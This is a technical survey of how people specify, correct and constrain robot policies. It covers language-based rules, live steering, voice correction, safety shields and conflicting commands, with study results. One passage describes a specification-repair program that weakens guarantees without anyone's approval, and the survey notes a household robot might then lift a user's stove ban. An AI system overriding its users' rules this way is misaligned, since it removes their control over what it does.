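With a language model, people can write a rule in ordinary words and leave the formal notation to the software. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, tested this for everyday plans, such as cooking a dinner or scheduling a week, rather than for robots:

1. GPT-4 extracts the requirements from the user's request and translates each into temporal logic, using a set of templates.
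2. It translates the formulas back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones.
3. The user sets a slider for how strictly each rule should apply.
4. A model checker, a program that tests every state of the plan against the rules, lists any violations.
5. GPT-4 revises the plan, with up to three attempts in total.

Twelve people each used four versions of the system, including one with all these features and one with only the language model. Adding the checks and controls improved their ratings of plan quality, usability and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure how often rules were broken.

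According to *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users found it hard to choose a number on the sliders and to tell what it would change. A lower setting made the software less likely to check the rule at all, which was not intuitive. U-Define replaces the slider with two labels, "hard" and "soft". A model checker tests the hard rules, which must never be broken, and a second language model gives each plan one to five stars for how well it follows the soft rules.

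In two studies, one with general users and one with experts, people rated U-Define as more useful and satisfying when they could choose between hard and soft rules. These labels would also suit overlays, where a hard rule could set an action's probability to zero and a soft one could only lower it. U-Define itself only ranks plans, listing those with the fewest violations first, so the user can still choose one that breaks a hard rule.

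U-Define also translates each hard rule back into English for the user to accept or delete. Its formulas for 36 rules written by participants were on average 83.12% similar to the researchers' formulas. This figure measures how similar the text is, so formulas with different meanings can still score high. For example, G(¬stove) means "never use the stove", while F(¬stove) means only "at some point, don't use the stove", but they differ in just one of nine characters.

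The translator made no mistakes of that kind, but it left out part of the logic in four rules. A rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became F(snack_given), which a snack at any time would satisfy. A user who read "a snack is given at some point" could notice that the condition about cooking was missing.

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model that edits a behaviour tree, a diagram that organises a robot's actions and conditions. Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, used it to extend a cleaning motion to a whole tray. After each edit, they rated whether it matched their request, which they could do without reading the diagram.

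Typed corrections can also change what a robot learns about its reward. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot to match assigned preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and watched the resulting behaviour in simulation. The system had learned the intended reward by the end of the corrections. Unlike a mask, this method changes the robot's behaviour through learning.

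The simplest interface is a list of house rules in the prompt of the language model that controls the robot. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests whether models follow such a list or just do what is customary. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes. Of 57 combinations of model and episode that had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones.

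So rewriting a sentence can change a robot's behaviour without retraining. But the 57 combinations were chosen because they had already passed, so the result doesn't show how often models obey house rules in general. No separate component enforces the list, and no users took part in the test.

### Comparing the interfaces

| Interface | User's input | What the user edits | Retraining needed? | Tested with | Main result |
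|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situated Live Programming | Zones and menus on a tablet | A program of trigger-action rules | No | 10 students | All completed the tasks, but half needed a partial reset in the first assembly |
| ARC-LfD | Shapes in a headset | Constraints on a learned motion | The software refits the motion, without new demonstrations | 1 researcher | Three skills adapted, in about two minutes each |
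| PARSEC | A complaint, then yes-or-no answers | Constraints on a motion planner | No | Three case studies | Faster correction than a baseline |
| Editable decision tree | A diagram on a screen | The policy itself | No | 50 people, 10 of whom could edit | Better final scores than with a fixed visible tree in one of two kitchens |
| VeriPlan | Text, tick boxes and sliders | Rules for checking a plan | No | 12 people | Better ratings than for a language model alone |
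| U-Define | Text and a hard or soft label | Rules for checking a plan | No | General users and experts | Better ratings when users chose the type of rule |
| Language-guided representation editing | Typed corrections | What the robot learns about its reward | Yes, the robot learns from the corrections | 12 people | Learned the intended reward |

None of these user studies had people edit rules laid over a frozen neural network. The breakfast robot's spoken overlays worked that way, but its researchers demonstrated them in case studies. The user studies support parts of the idea, for example that people with little programming experience can write if-then rules, but they don't show how well people would manage a set of overlays.

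### Does seeing the rule help people predict the robot?

The studies in the table measured scores, completed tasks and opinions, so they provide indirect evidence on whether people can predict what a robot will do from its rules. Testing this directly would mean showing people a rule, describing a situation, and asking what the robot will do next.

In the study by Paleja and colleagues, people who saw the fixed tree scored no better than those who didn't. With ten people per group, though, a comparison can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. The trees were also so small that people might have worked out the teammate's habits by playing. Even people who can correctly predict what a poor teammate will do may not be able to score more points with it. Paleja and colleagues cite earlier research in which decision trees did help people work out what a model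 would do.

People can misread rules they wrote themselves. One of Senft and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to move holders, the bottom parts of the assembly, from a green zone to a yellow one, and chose the condition "holder is not in yellow zone". The participant meant each holder that was not yet in the yellow zone, but the software treated the condition as true only when that zone contained no holders. With three holders in the green zone, the participant would expect all three to move, but the robot would stop after moving one because the yellow zone would then contain a holder.

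Experts make similar mistakes. One of VeriPlan's published templates covers a robot that should clean until it has finished or its battery runs out. The formula is

G(robotCleaning U (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead)),

where ∨ means "or". The ¬ reverses the condition on the battery. As written, the formula requires nothing of a robot with a working battery, but a robot with a dead one must go on cleaning until it finishes or gets more power.

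People may find a robot predictable despite such errors. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a study in which novices programmed an assistive robot through a language model and rated the predictability of its output on a seven-point scale. The participant with the three holders might have given a high rating just before the robot stopped.

More direct evidence supports showing people the movement a robot is about to make. In an experiment by Rosen and colleagues, cited by Luebbers and colleagues, people were faster and more accurate at judging whether a robot arm would hit nearby objects when a headset displayed the arm's planned path. A preview shows what the software will do with a rule, including any effect of a misreading, but only in the current situation. Some of Senft and colleagues' participants asked for similar help, including a display of what an action would do and a warning before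 two rules conflicted.

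## How can people correct a robot while it is moving?

A momentary correction changes a robot's current action without setting a standing rule. For example, if a kitchen robot is reaching for the blue bowl and a person wants the white one today but has no lasting preference, they can point at the white bowl, say "the other one", or push the arm sideways.

### Pointing, sketching and nudging

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for steering a frozen policy this way. The person can click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path, or push the arm by hand. The method suits policies that generate whole motions and can continue in several ways from the same situation.

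The software turns each input, z, into a misfit score, ξ, for any motion the policy might produce. For a click, a depth camera converts the pixel into a point in space, and ξ is the average distance between that point and the positions s₁ to s_T along the motion:

ξ = (‖s₁ − z‖ + … + ‖s_T − z‖) / T.

If a person sketches a path, the software scores a motion by adding up the distances between its positions and the corresponding positions on the sketch. If a person pushes the arm, any motion that doesn't begin with the positions they moved it through gets an infinite score.

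Wang and colleagues compared six ways of generating a motion. Three of them work only with a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a motion over many small steps, a process called denoising.

| Method | How it uses the person's input |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ignores it, as a baseline |
| Output perturbation | Replaces the start of the motion with the person's own movement, then lets the policy continue from there |
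| Post-hoc ranking | Draws a batch of motions and picks the one with the lowest ξ |
| Biased initialisation | Starts denoising from a noisy copy of the input instead of pure noise |
| Guided diffusion | Pushes the motion towards a lower ξ at every denoising step |
| Stochastic sampling | Applies the same push, but repeats each step several times before reducing the noise further |

The repetition in stochastic sampling matters because of how the policy and the input combine. Suppose a pan is in the gripper's way. The policy has learned to pass it on the left or the right, but the person carelessly sketches a line through it, slightly left of center. The numbers below are illustrative.

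| Route | Policy | Fit with the sketch | Average of the two | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the pan | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Through the pan | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Right of the pan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Guided diffusion behaves roughly like the average, so it can hit the pan. Stochastic sampling comes closer to the product,

π′(motion) ∝ π(motion) × exp(−ξ),

and picks the valid route nearest to the sketch. Advise multiplies the policy by the person's feedback in the same way.

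### Following the person or moving sensibly

A diffusion policy had learned to move around a simulated maze without hitting walls. The researchers steered it with 100 sketches, some of which ran through walls.

| Method | Average distance from the sketch | Motions that hit a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.18 | 6% |
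| Stochastic sampling | 0.12 | 1% |

Stochastic sampling followed the sketches most closely and caused no more collisions than the unsteered policy. Post-hoc ranking was just as safe, but its best motion was farther from the sketch (0.16 against 0.10) because it can only choose from motions the policy produces. If the intended motion has a 2% chance on each draw, a batch of 32 draws contains it less than half the time.

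The trade-off was worse on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 120 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave or the sink. The robot started on a randomly chosen skill, and the user tried to switch it to another.

| Method | Intended skill | Valid, successful execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
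| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm conveyed the user's intention best, but in 59% of cases the robot attempted the right skill and failed because the push had moved the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. Clicking with stochastic sampling was the best compromise, although it also produced more failures than leaving the robot alone. Guided diffusion did poorly partly because the researchers had to keep the guidance weak, since stronger guidance made the motions incoherent.

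In a simulated block-stacking task, guided diffusion worked better when researchers switched the guidance off for the last half of the denoising steps. With guidance throughout, the robot went for the block the user wanted in 86% of trials but completed the move in only 15%. With guidance in the first half only, it chose the right block and completed the move in 67% of trials. The early steps settle which block the arm goes to, and the later ones restore the smooth movement the policy learned.

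Wang and colleagues name the cost of the sampling as a limitation and did not run a user study.

### Why steering does not forbid anything

Steering acts like a permissive overlay, making one option more likely without excluding the others. If pointing at the microwave multiplied the odds that the kitchen robot would choose it by ten, the robot would still use the stove nearly one time in five. Even with stochastic sampling, the robot in the toy kitchen used a skill the user had not chosen in 29% of attempts.

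Like a mask, steering by multiplication can't add a motion that the policy lacks. If the user points at an unfamiliar toaster, the method searches for the nearest motion that is likely under the policy. If the toaster is next to the stove, that motion could be reaching for the stove. A mask on the stove would prevent this no matter where the user pointed.

Steering has an advantage over masking when the user knows exactly what they want, because they can specify it with a click instead of leaving the policy to choose an alternative.

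### Correcting a robot by voice

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot whose policy has two levels. The high-level policy selects a short instruction based on the scene, such as "pick up the sponge", and the low-level policy turns it into joint movements. When a person says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", their words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction, and no weights change at that moment.

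The system also saves each correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke. Engineers later train the high-level policy on these records, while the low-level policy stays frozen. The experiments therefore measure the immediate effect of corrections separately from the effect of training on them. The table shows the increase in success rate, in percentage points, at different stages of each task, with 20 trials per condition.

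| Task | Gain while a person corrects the robot | Gain after training, with no one correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Scooping trail mix into a bag | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Wiping sweets off a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Without corrections, the robot packed one object in 65% of trials but never packed all three. After training, it began to correct itself, for example by choosing "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research.

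This works only because the low-level policy has learned to respond to many such phrases. The data for the bag task alone contained about 1,200 different instructions, including corrections that operators recorded after watching the robot fail. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on the low-level policy, since the robot sometimes failed even when a person chose nearly ideal instructions.

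Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, describe a system called OLAF in which a spoken correction has no immediate effect except to stop the robot. (In the experiments, people typed their corrections.) It works as follows:

1. The person stops the robot when it seems to be failing and says what it should have done, such as "Move to your left to pick up the tomato sauce."
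2. GPT-4 receives the positions of the robot and the objects, the correction, and a list of small movements, and picks the movement that fits best.
3. The software adds that movement to the robot's recorded actions just before the stop, since people typically notice a mistake one or two seconds late.
4. The policy trains on the altered recordings together with the original demonstrations.

On four simulated tasks, success after retraining averaged 64%, compared with 46% for a policy trained on the same recordings without the alterations. The average was 55% when GPT-4 chose the movements without seeing the person's words, so about half of the gain came from the corrections. On a physical arm, where people also took over by remote control, the alterations raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another.

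Training lets the policy connect a correction to what the robot saw at the time. A robot that followed "move to your left" on every later attempt would move the wrong way whenever the tomato sauce was on its right.

### Steering by hand gestures

Continuous movements, such as turning an object to look at its underside, are hard to describe in words. In *Learn from Human Teams* (Chen, Shek and Liu, 2021), people controlled a robot arm by moving one hand. The arm held a piece of metal that stood in for a part too hot to touch, and the user had to inspect every side of it. Fifteen people had invented their own gestures for each direction while another person moved a box to match. A network trained on recordings of these sessions translated new gestures into movements of the arm.

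Eleven people, five of them new to the system, did the inspection with gestures and with the manufacturer's joystick. They found the gestures easier to understand and seldom needed trial and error, but the joystick gave finer control. The inspection took them on average 1.89 times as long with gestures, and delay was their most frequent complaint.

Part of the delay came from the cameras, which took 258 milliseconds on average to detect the hand. For safety, the software then averaged the last ten predicted movements, which arrived ten times a second, and sent the arm a new command only twice a second. If a user suddenly reversed their hand movement, the arm would therefore need roughly 1.2 to 1.7 seconds to follow fully. Users also had to ask a human operator to pause the robot whenever they wanted to reposition their hand.

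When asked to imagine a system without lag, most participants said they would prefer gestures in everyday production. This does not show that they would have chosen the system they tried.

### Steering large pretrained policies

By 2026, researchers had tried similar corrections on VLA policies. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, take a simple approach. The user holds a game controller, and at every control step the software mixes their command with that of a frozen π0.5:

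movement = α × policy's movement + (1 − α) × person's movement.

When the user lets go, α is 1 and the policy has full control again. While the user is steering, α is 0 in the takeover version and 0.5 in the equal blend. A third version sets α by how closely the user's and the policy's movements agree: 0.998 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0.002 if they are opposed.

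Thirteen people used each version on a physical arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

| Who controlled the arm | Success | Share of time the person steered |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blend | 64.3% | 45% |
| Blend by agreement | 67.2% | 43% |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 44% |

People and the policy together did far better than either alone, but the participants watched through a webcam, which makes remote control harder. In another test, an experienced user in the same room as the robot completed three tasks every time without the policy. Blending can also produce a path that neither the person nor the policy would have taken alone. If the policy is going left around an obstacle and the person steers at right angles to it, the robot may hit the obstacle.

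A man with quadriplegia who was an expert at controlling robot arms succeeded equally often on the physical arm with and without blending. He was 15.5% faster with blending, but he preferred full control and found it less work.

Zhou and colleagues also compared blending with Wang and colleagues' 2024 method on 34 simulated tasks. A small diffusion policy succeeded in 45% of episodes on its own, 66% with Wang's method and 93% with blending. But with blending, an expert made live adjustments, while Wang's method received only a target position, so the difference in success partly reflects how much help the person gave.

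A user who doesn't want to drive the arm can draw on the camera image instead. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of reweighting, which can only favour motions the policy already produces. A separate, smaller network turns a point, a drawn line or a rough direction into a draft movement. The software adds noise to the draft, and the frozen policy denoises it. With no noise the robot carries out the draft exactly, and with full noise the draft has no effect. The software adds more noise each time the policy plans its next few movements, so the user's influence fades.

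The robot moved in the indicated direction after at least 97% of corrections with each of three policies. Task progress ranged from 52% to 90% depending on the policy and the target, compared with 46% to 60% without steering. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users did about as well as experienced users but had to intervene more often. The policy needs no retraining, but the interface's small network had to be trained on 500 recorded movements from the same robot.

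Researchers can also intervene while a policy is composing a movement. Some VLA policies generate a movement as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), one such policy always picked up the wrong block in response to two commands. When the researchers replaced less than a quarter of its tokens with ones that led towards the correct block, it succeeded every time. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) extends live correction to robot hands with several fingers, which RoboPrompt does not support. It maps the operator's finger movements relative to their starting position, so the robot keeps its grip when the operator intervenes.

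### How quickly does the robot respond?

The published times measure different parts of the process, so they don't form a ranking.

| System | Input | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS | Game controller | about 15 ms | From the controller to the arm, which receives 15 commands a second |
| Inference-Time Policy Steering | Click or push | about 140 ms | One cycle of the policy, which ran at 7 per second |
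| Gesture control | Hand movement | 258 ms | Detecting the hand, before averaging and the wait for the next command |
| OLAF | Typed sentence | 1–5 s | One query to a language model, made after the attempt and before retraining |

Spoken corrections to a VLA policy are further delayed because the robot first carries out some of the movements it has already planned, as *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) explains. In Zhou and colleagues' physical tests, the policy planned eight movements at a time, carried out at 15 per second, so a new correction could be delayed by about half a second. The game controller avoids this delay because the software mixes in the person's command at every step.

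*VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot that listens while it works. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. In 30 trials each of speech interruption, task switching and emergency stops, the robot nearly always complied. In the few failures, it mistook a new command for conversation and answered aloud without changing what it was doing.

The computation needed for sampling limited the 2024 method, but it has since fallen. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) reports drawing five candidate plans from a VLA policy and ranking them while the robot kept running at 15 commands a second on one graphics card. The ranking took less than a millisecond. A model supplied the path to follow, but the same ranking could use a path sketched by a person.

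With the faster interfaces, the longest delay is now the person's reaction time. If someone takes one to two seconds to notice a mistake, a gripper moving at 0.30 metres per second travels 30 to 60 centimetres in that time. A safety filter or an action mask doesn't depend on anyone noticing, so live correction is a poor substitute for either when the first mistake would do harm.

### What remains after the correction

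Blending and steering by clicks leave no change in the robot's software once the input stops, apart from brief exceptions such as a five-second hold on the gripper in SAPS. They do change the robot's position, which can affect what it does next. If a person guides the arm past the stove to the microwave, the policy may well carry on with the microwave because that is now in front of it. The next morning, the policy is as likely as before to start with the stove. If that chance is 0.60 at each breakfast, the person would have to step in about four times a week, and be in the room to do it, whereas a standing ban takes one command.

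Some systems store the correction and use it again. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a short push in that direction, which the software adds to the frozen policy's movements on every later attempt. Writing a correction took 40 to 80 seconds. After the researchers moved the base of a physical arm, the policy, π0.5, picked and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials without corrections and in all 30 with stored corrections. With an unfamiliar object, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30.

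The method helps only if the robot is going for the right object but misjudges how far or how hard to move. Two VLA policies made this kind of error in less than a quarter of the instructions they failed in simulation. Every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes failed, with or without a correction.

A stored correction has no condition, so it also acts when nothing is wrong. On a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, replaying one correction in all 50 episodes fixed 5 of the 9 that had failed but caused failures in 8 of the 41 that had succeeded. *OopsieRecover* (2026) adds a condition by using a vision-language model to find the objects that mattered in the original correction, then applying the correction only if the new scene is similar enough to the original failure. This makes a momentary correction similar to a rule overlay, but its condition is a similarity score that the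 user can't read rather than a predicate such as "the stove is on".

Corrections last longest when the robot is trained on them. Zou and colleagues also retrained their policies on successful corrected attempts. Over two or three rounds, the success rate of π0.5 on three tasks rose by 15.5%, and the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. But nobody can undo a single trained correction by deleting it from a list. Shi and colleagues' robot also accepts preferences, such as more chocolate in the trail mix, and its training data don't distinguish a preference for today from a mistake the robot should never repeat, so if enough people asked for extra chocolate, the robot might start adding it for everyone.

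## What goes wrong when users constrain a policy?

A command that restricts a frozen policy can leave the robot with nothing it may do, or with choices it has hardly practised.

### When no action is left

Suppose a user bans the stove because the room is hot, and later bans the microwave because it is noisy. They then ask for breakfast and say it must be served hot. The robot's only other options are to serve cereal, which is cold, or to give spoken guidance, which serves nothing. Every action now breaks a rule, so the action mask leaves the robot nothing to choose from.

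A set of rules is satisfiable if at least one course of events obeys all of them. It is realizable if the robot can obey them whatever the people and things around it do. If the user bans only the stove, "serve it hot" is satisfiable because the robot can use the microwave, but it isn't realizable if someone else might occupy the microwave all morning.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield "proper" if it has a permitted action for every situation. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields already guarantee this when the robot chooses from a list of actions, and the 2024 method extends the guarantee to continuous motion. Before the robot starts, a program uses a model of how the robot moves to check whether the rules are realizable, that is, whether they always leave a permitted action.

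The researchers showed why this check matters with a simulated robot that drives to a target among unknown obstacles. Its rules forbid collisions. They also forbid repeating a recent action from the same position, so that the robot doesn't go back and forth forever. A grid determines which actions count as the same. The researchers skipped the check, ran 500 episodes with each setting, and counted the episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

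| Recent moves the shield remembers | Action grid of size 3 | Size 5 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With a coarse grid and a long memory, the robot often had no allowed moves left. With the finest grid, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the check showed that a shield with a memory of 100 moves could still reach a dead end. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the finest grid extends to 0.7%. At that rate, a robot doing ten tasks a day would get stuck about once every two weeks.

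A directive given during a task changes the rules, so the program would have to repeat the check. If the rules are not realizable, the robot needs a fallback. Thumm and Althoff's arm follows a stopping motion that the shield has already verified, and Pranger and Könighofer's library permits the least risky action. Agarwal and Raghunathan's multi-link filter has no safe fallback yet, though they suggest adding one. It logs the problem and carries out the policy's original command, so the arm loses its protection when the constraints are hardest to meet. Stopping, often the obvious fallback, is unsafe when a robot is holding a pan over a flame.

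When the user's own commands conflict, the robot can ask which one to drop. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) describes how to find a minimal set of requirements that a robot cannot meet together. If the user had given ten commands, this method could pick out "no stove", "no microwave" and "serve it hot" as the ones that conflict. Dropping any one of the three would resolve that conflict, and the other seven could stay as they are.

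### Safe but unfinished

A robot can obey a safety rule such as "don't go near the stove" by standing still all day, but a liveness rule requires something to happen eventually, such as serving breakfast.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues measured the effects of a shield that enforces only safety. They removed the distance readings from a trained navigation policy's inputs, so that it often drove into obstacles, but let the shield keep receiving those readings.

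| Rules in the shield | Reached the target | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| No collisions | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| No collisions, no repeated moves | 47% | 1% | 52% |
| The same, choosing the safe action closest to the policy's | 69% | 1% | 30% |

The collision rule mostly turned crashes into timeouts, because the robot moved back and forth until the episode ended. Forbidding repeated moves helped it escape this loop, and choosing actions close to the policy's own choice helped more. Two fully trained policies succeeded almost as often with the collision rule as without it, at 87%. A shield therefore blocks progress mainly when the policy keeps proposing actions that the rules forbid.

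Liveness also depends on what the robot may assume about its surroundings. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) divides each specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must keep. In one example, a mine pump must run after the water rises but stay off after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other.

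Their program repairs the specification while the system is in use:

1. A monitor watches for events that break an assumption, and pauses the agent when it finds one.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
4. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, "pump after high water" becomes "pump after high water unless there is methane".
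5. The second program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and that the agent still has a permitted action in its current situation. They also required the system to eventually clear high water, which was possible only under the further assumption that the methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps at a time. Otherwise, the methane could block the pump forever. Similarly, a robot that must heat soup but stay away from the stove while a pot is on it needs the assumption that someone will eventually move the pot. If this assumption is stated, the user knows what the robot is waiting for.

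In the test, high water and methane sometimes occurred together, although they never had in training. A reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Kept the repaired guarantees | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program from the original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed program from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learned agent, fixed shield that lets any action through at a dead end | 0% | −747 |
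| Learned agent, shield repaired during use | 100% | −765 |

Repairing the shield achieved full compliance and reduced reward only slightly. In a second test, with the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine's oxygen began to run out faster than the designers had assumed. Shields built on the old assumption succeeded in at most 1% of episodes, while the repaired shield succeeded in all of them. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and weakened only the rules that required the submarine to reach divers who were now too deep.

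The shield keeps a goal reachable but doesn't make the agent pursue it. Both tests were simulations with a small set of true-or-false conditions, and repairs may take too long when there are many rules. The program also weakens guarantees without anyone's approval, which would be a problem in a household robot. The pump's rule about high water was meant to prevent flooding. If a robot repaired the three breakfast commands in the same way, it might lift the ban on the stove even if the user would rather eat cereal.

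### Outside the policy's training

A constraint can also push a frozen policy into situations it handles badly. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an arm that put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. A control-barrier filter moved the arm aside whenever the person came near. The policy often failed to recover from these unfamiliar positions, and it finished the task in 43% of attempts.

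One safety filter protects a person by slowing or stopping the arm along the path the policy has already chosen. With this filter, the policy finished 80% of attempts, compared with 77% without a filter. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs don't show whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly. The filter formally guarantees that the designers' safety limits hold, provided that sensor errors and the person's speed stay within known bounds. But if the hazard doesn't move away, such as a pan standing in the arm's path, the arm stops and the task remains unfinished.

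The mismatch matters less when the policy rarely needs correcting. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that a learned safety filter let a strong policy work without unnecessary interventions. A stove ban is harder to handle because it blocks the action the kitchen policy selects 60% of the time.

Another remedy is to train the policy with the constraint. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot that leads a person by a rigid harness. Before each step, a shield predicts where the robot and the person would be after each possible action. It scales down the probability of unsafe actions by a suppression factor, β. Setting β to 0 blocks those actions entirely, as an action mask does, while setting it to 1 leaves the policy unchanged.

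The researchers varied β in training, then tested the policies in simulation with β at 0. The last row shows a policy trained and tested without a shield. Each cell gives the share of episodes without a collision, followed by the average number of collisions per episode.

| β in training | β in use | Ideal sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | learning diverged | learning diverged |
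| 0.1 | 0 | 96%, 0.04 | 68%, 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84%, 1.46 | 84%, 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 88%, 1.80 | 64%, 2.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 92%, 1.40 | 72%, 3.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 32%, 8.20 | 52%, 3.96 |

The two bottom rows compare the same kind of policy with and without a shield added after training, which is how a shield would be added to a frozen policy. The shield raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92% with ideal sensors, but only from 52% to 72% with noisy ones. With noise, mild suppression during training worked best. Full suppression made learning diverge, probably because the robot could not explore enough. The results don't change steadily with β, so 0.5 is only a rough estimate of the best value.

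The physical robot, trained with a β of 0.5 and used with a β of 0, guided a blindfolded sighted person along three routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. Its designers knew in advance that it would have to avoid obstacles, whereas the designers of a kitchen robot can't know which appliance a user will ban. They could train the kitchen policy with different appliances unavailable at random, but the guide-robot study did not test this kind of preparation.

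### When the robot misjudges the situation

The guide robot's shield sometimes failed even in simulation because the laser scanner had blind spots. The 1% of collisions in Kim, Corsi and colleagues' experiment had a similar cause, and the researchers expect more distance sensors to prevent them.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how errors in a hazard's estimated position affect a filter. When they shifted the estimate for a stationary hazard by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, measured as the reduction in collisions. At 5 centimetres it kept 73%. When the hazard itself moved 5 centimetres and the estimate did not, the filter kept only 28%. More frequent updates did not solve the problem, because the tracker's estimate was off by nearly 5 centimetres at every update rate they tested.

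If designers know the largest likely error, they can widen the safety margin by that amount, as Römer and colleagues do. This doesn't help with an object that the robot fails to detect. Suppose a rule bans the stove while a child is in the kitchen, and the camera misses the child in 5% of images. If the robot checks one image before choosing, and would pick the stove 60% of the time without the ban, it picks the stove with a child present 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.60). The designers could keep the ban in force until three images in a row show no child. The chance of missing the child would then fall from 5% to about 0.01% if the errors were independent, but a child sitting behind the counter may be hidden in all three images.

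### Mistaken and forgotten commands

People who use guide dogs sometimes say "left" too early or too late, or face slightly the wrong way when they say "forward". The dog is expected to compensate, and Kim, Kothari and colleagues trained their robot to do the same. After an early "left" in a corridor, it should take the next available turn, or stop if there isn't one. On two of the physical routes the user mistimed some turns, and the robot corrected for them.

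A robot that has learned what users' commands usually mean can compensate when a user misspeaks. An action mask enforces the rule as stated, so if the user says "microwave" when they mean "stove", it blocks the microwave. Having the robot read the rule back gives the user a chance to notice the slip and would also catch translation errors.

A correct command can also stay in force after it is no longer needed. Someone who bans the stove while cleaning it may forget to lift the ban, and might not notice for weeks because the robot still brings breakfast. Vision-language models handle explicit changes fairly well. In the household benchmark *LUDIUS*, when a person changed or withdrew a request, models adjusted or stopped the action in progress in about 88% of episodes. A forgotten ban is different because nobody tells the robot that anything has changed.

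None of these studies tested an expiry rule for directives. The robot could ask "Until when?" as it accepts a command, and a ban based on preference could then lapse by default. A ban made because of a gas leak should stay until someone confirms that the leak is fixed, so the robot could send a reminder instead of lifting it. The robot would also have to ask for the reason, since both bans use the same words.

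### When two people disagree

Prohibitions from several people are easy to combine. If Anna bans the stove and Ben bans the microwave, the robot can choose only from the actions that both permit, though together their bans may leave it with none. But if Anna bans the stove and Ben asks for an egg fried on it, the robot has to choose which command to follow.

Such cases are difficult for current models. In *LUDIUS*, every frontier model had its lowest success rate on the episodes about managing several people. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 77% of these episodes and 83.5% of the whole benchmark. The skill that covers conflicting requests was one of the three weakest, which had average pass rates between 63% and 68%. These figures measure a model's judgement in simulated homes, with no separate component to enforce a priority order.

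Other researchers have proposed explicit ways to settle conflicts. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that treats a second person's command during a task as a conflict, and uses GPT-4o to choose a response that suits the user's preferences. This assumes that the robot knows whose preferences count. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses gradual argumentation, in which supporting arguments strengthen an argument and attacking arguments weaken it. This can show people why one preference was chosen over another.

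For machines that lift people, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the controls on the platform to override all other controls for the same movement, except the emergency stop. This gives the people whom the movement could injure priority over someone operating the machine from the ground. A household robot could likewise give the most weight to commands from whoever is closest to the danger.

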